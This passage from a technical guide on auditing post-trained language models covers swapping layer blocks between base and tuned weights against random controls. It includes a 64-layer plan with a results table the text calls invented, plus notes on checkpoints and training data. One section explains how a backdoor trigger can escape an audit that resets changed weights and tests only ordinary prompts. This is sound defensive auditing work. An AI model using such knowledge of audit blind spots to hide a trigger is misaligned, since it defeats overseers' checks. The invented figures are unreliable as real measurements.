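4. Graft the candidates into the base model and revert them in the post-trained one.
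5. Repeat both swaps with random sets that match the candidates in number of weights and size of change.
6. Score other behaviors in the same hybrids, including general ability, to rule out swaps that simply damage the model.
7. Report what the audit did not test, such as other languages, long conversations, unknown triggers or combinations of components.

The order matters. An auditor who sees the results before choosing the groups can nearly always find one that seems special.

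### A plan for a 64-layer model

If the model has 64 layers and the auditor doesn't know where to start, a reasonable first round divides it into eight blocks of eight layers. Zheng and colleagues exchanged a block of this size in their 64-layer programming models and moved about half of the behavioral difference, so a block this size is small enough to be informative and large enough to have a visible effect.

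The auditor grafts each block into the base model and reverts it in the post-trained model. Each of these 16 swaps gets three controls, which exchange eight whole layers drawn at random from the other 56. The auditor redraws any set whose total squared change is far from the block's. The total is

$$8 \text{ blocks} \times 2 \text{ directions} \times (1 \text{ real} + 3 \text{ control swaps}) = 64 \text{ evaluations},$$

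plus one for each of the original models.

Here are invented results, as shares of the difference in score between the two original models:

| Layers | Recovery from grafting | Highest control | Cost of reverting | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 20% |
| 8–15 | 4% | 13% | 5% | 22% |
| 16–23 | 8% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| 24–31 | 35% | 9% | 48% | 15% |
| 32–39 | 22% | 11% | 37% | 17% |
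| 40–47 | 6% | 16% | 9% | 21% |
| 48–55 | 1% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| 56–63 | 0% | 14% | 1% | 20% |

Layers 24 to 39 stand out in both directions. The controls for the other blocks have larger effects than the blocks themselves. This is expected if the behavior depends on the middle of the network, since each of those controls contains, on average, two or three layers from the important blocks.

If the blocks acted independently, the recoveries and the losses would each total 100%. Here the recoveries total 78% and the losses 119%, so some changes work better when others are present. The next step is to graft and revert layers 24 to 39 as one group.

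Three controls are enough for a first look but make a weak statistical test. If a block is no more important than a random set, its real swap still has a one in four chance of having the largest effect of the four swaps. With eight such blocks, an auditor should expect two to rank first by chance in each direction. The margins in the table are more persuasive than the wins.

The auditor can confirm the result by testing the combined group against 19 new control sets on the prompts set aside earlier. An ordinary group would beat all 19 in a given direction only 5% of the time. Testing both directions takes another 40 evaluations.

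The number of prompts matters too. With 500 prompts, a yes-or-no score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two original models differ by 40 points, one standard error is nearly 6% of the gap, so a recovery of 6% could easily be noise.

Other patterns call for different next steps:

| Result compared with the controls | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect from both grafting and reverting | The block's changes matter in both models | Divide the block into layers, then into attention and MLPs |
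| Large recovery, little cost | Changes elsewhere can do the same job, or the score has reached its ceiling | Use a continuous score and revert several blocks together |
| Little recovery, large cost | The block depends on changes elsewhere | Graft it together with earlier blocks |
| Little effect from any block | The behavior depends on many blocks, or several can replace each other | Swap halves and quarters of the model |
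| Recovery below zero or far above 100% | The parts of the hybrid may not fit together | Inspect the raw answers and test neighboring cuts |
| Other behaviors change just as much | The swap has a general effect | Look for a smaller group |

If neither half of the model recovers much of the behavior when grafted alone, the behavior probably needs changes in both. An auditor could then report with some confidence that no single region is sufficient.

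### Unsafe inferences

Shiromani's measurements of RL runs showed that a small weight difference does not mean that little changed. Measures of internal activity can also miss a change. Chen, Le and colleagues found that GRPO training improved their models' accuracy on the task, but the trained models' feature pairs differed from the base model's no more than repeated runs differed from each other. They rightly describe this as a failure to detect a change.

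An auditor also cannot safely dismiss a layer just because its weights did not change. As in the refusal example, the layer may carry out a behavior that a change elsewhere switched on. To find out, the auditor has to disable the layer or replace its activations.

An auditor also can't assume that resetting the most-changed weights will remove a behavior. Ye and colleagues found that undoing the largest relative changes often made their models better at what they had learned. This mistake could be dangerous if the model has a backdoor. An auditor might reset the most-changed weights, try a thousand ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong, but the model would have passed the same test before the reset because none of the prompts contained the trigger. The auditor can confirm that the reset removed the behavior only by testing prompts that produced it beforehand.

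### What checkpoints and training data add

An auditor who has checkpoints from between the training stages can score each one for the behavior, see when it appeared, and analyze only the weight change made at that stage. This matters most for small stages that follow large ones. If SFT moves the weights by 15% of their norm and RL then moves them by 0.1%, RL accounts for roughly one part in 22,500 of the squared change. Ranking parts of the total weight change by size would then pick out almost only SFT's changes, even if RL had produced the behavior.

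The checkpoint from just before fine-tuning is less important for recognizing the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the original base models instead of the chat models from just before fine-tuning. The difference then also included all the ordinary chat training, but the agent identified the false facts about equally well.

Training data can reveal what the weights usually can't, such as the prompts that trigger a behavior. An auditor can search the data for rare strings that accompany unusual answers and try them on the model. But finding a subject in the data does not show that the model learned much from it. When Zhong and Raghunathan sampled OLMo's training data, three of the model's directions reflected Midjourney prompts, though these appeared in only about 0.1% of examples. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the examples,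 but the model solved only 8.5% of GSM8K's school math problems.

Knowing where the training answers came from also helps. Chen, Razin and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions with answers from a larger model. The model gained 11.1 points on that task and lost 38.5 on average on others. With RL, which uses the model's own answers, it gained 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. In smaller tests with Qwen models, SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. SFT on another model's answers is therefore a reason to test old abilities with particular care.

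An auditor who also has the data and the training code can train control models, which isn't possible from the weights alone. Repeating the post-training with new random seeds shows how much of a difference is reproducible, and training on the same prompts with ordinary answers shows which findings come from the prompts. For a large model, each control can take as much compute as the original post-training, so the developer may be the only one able to run them.
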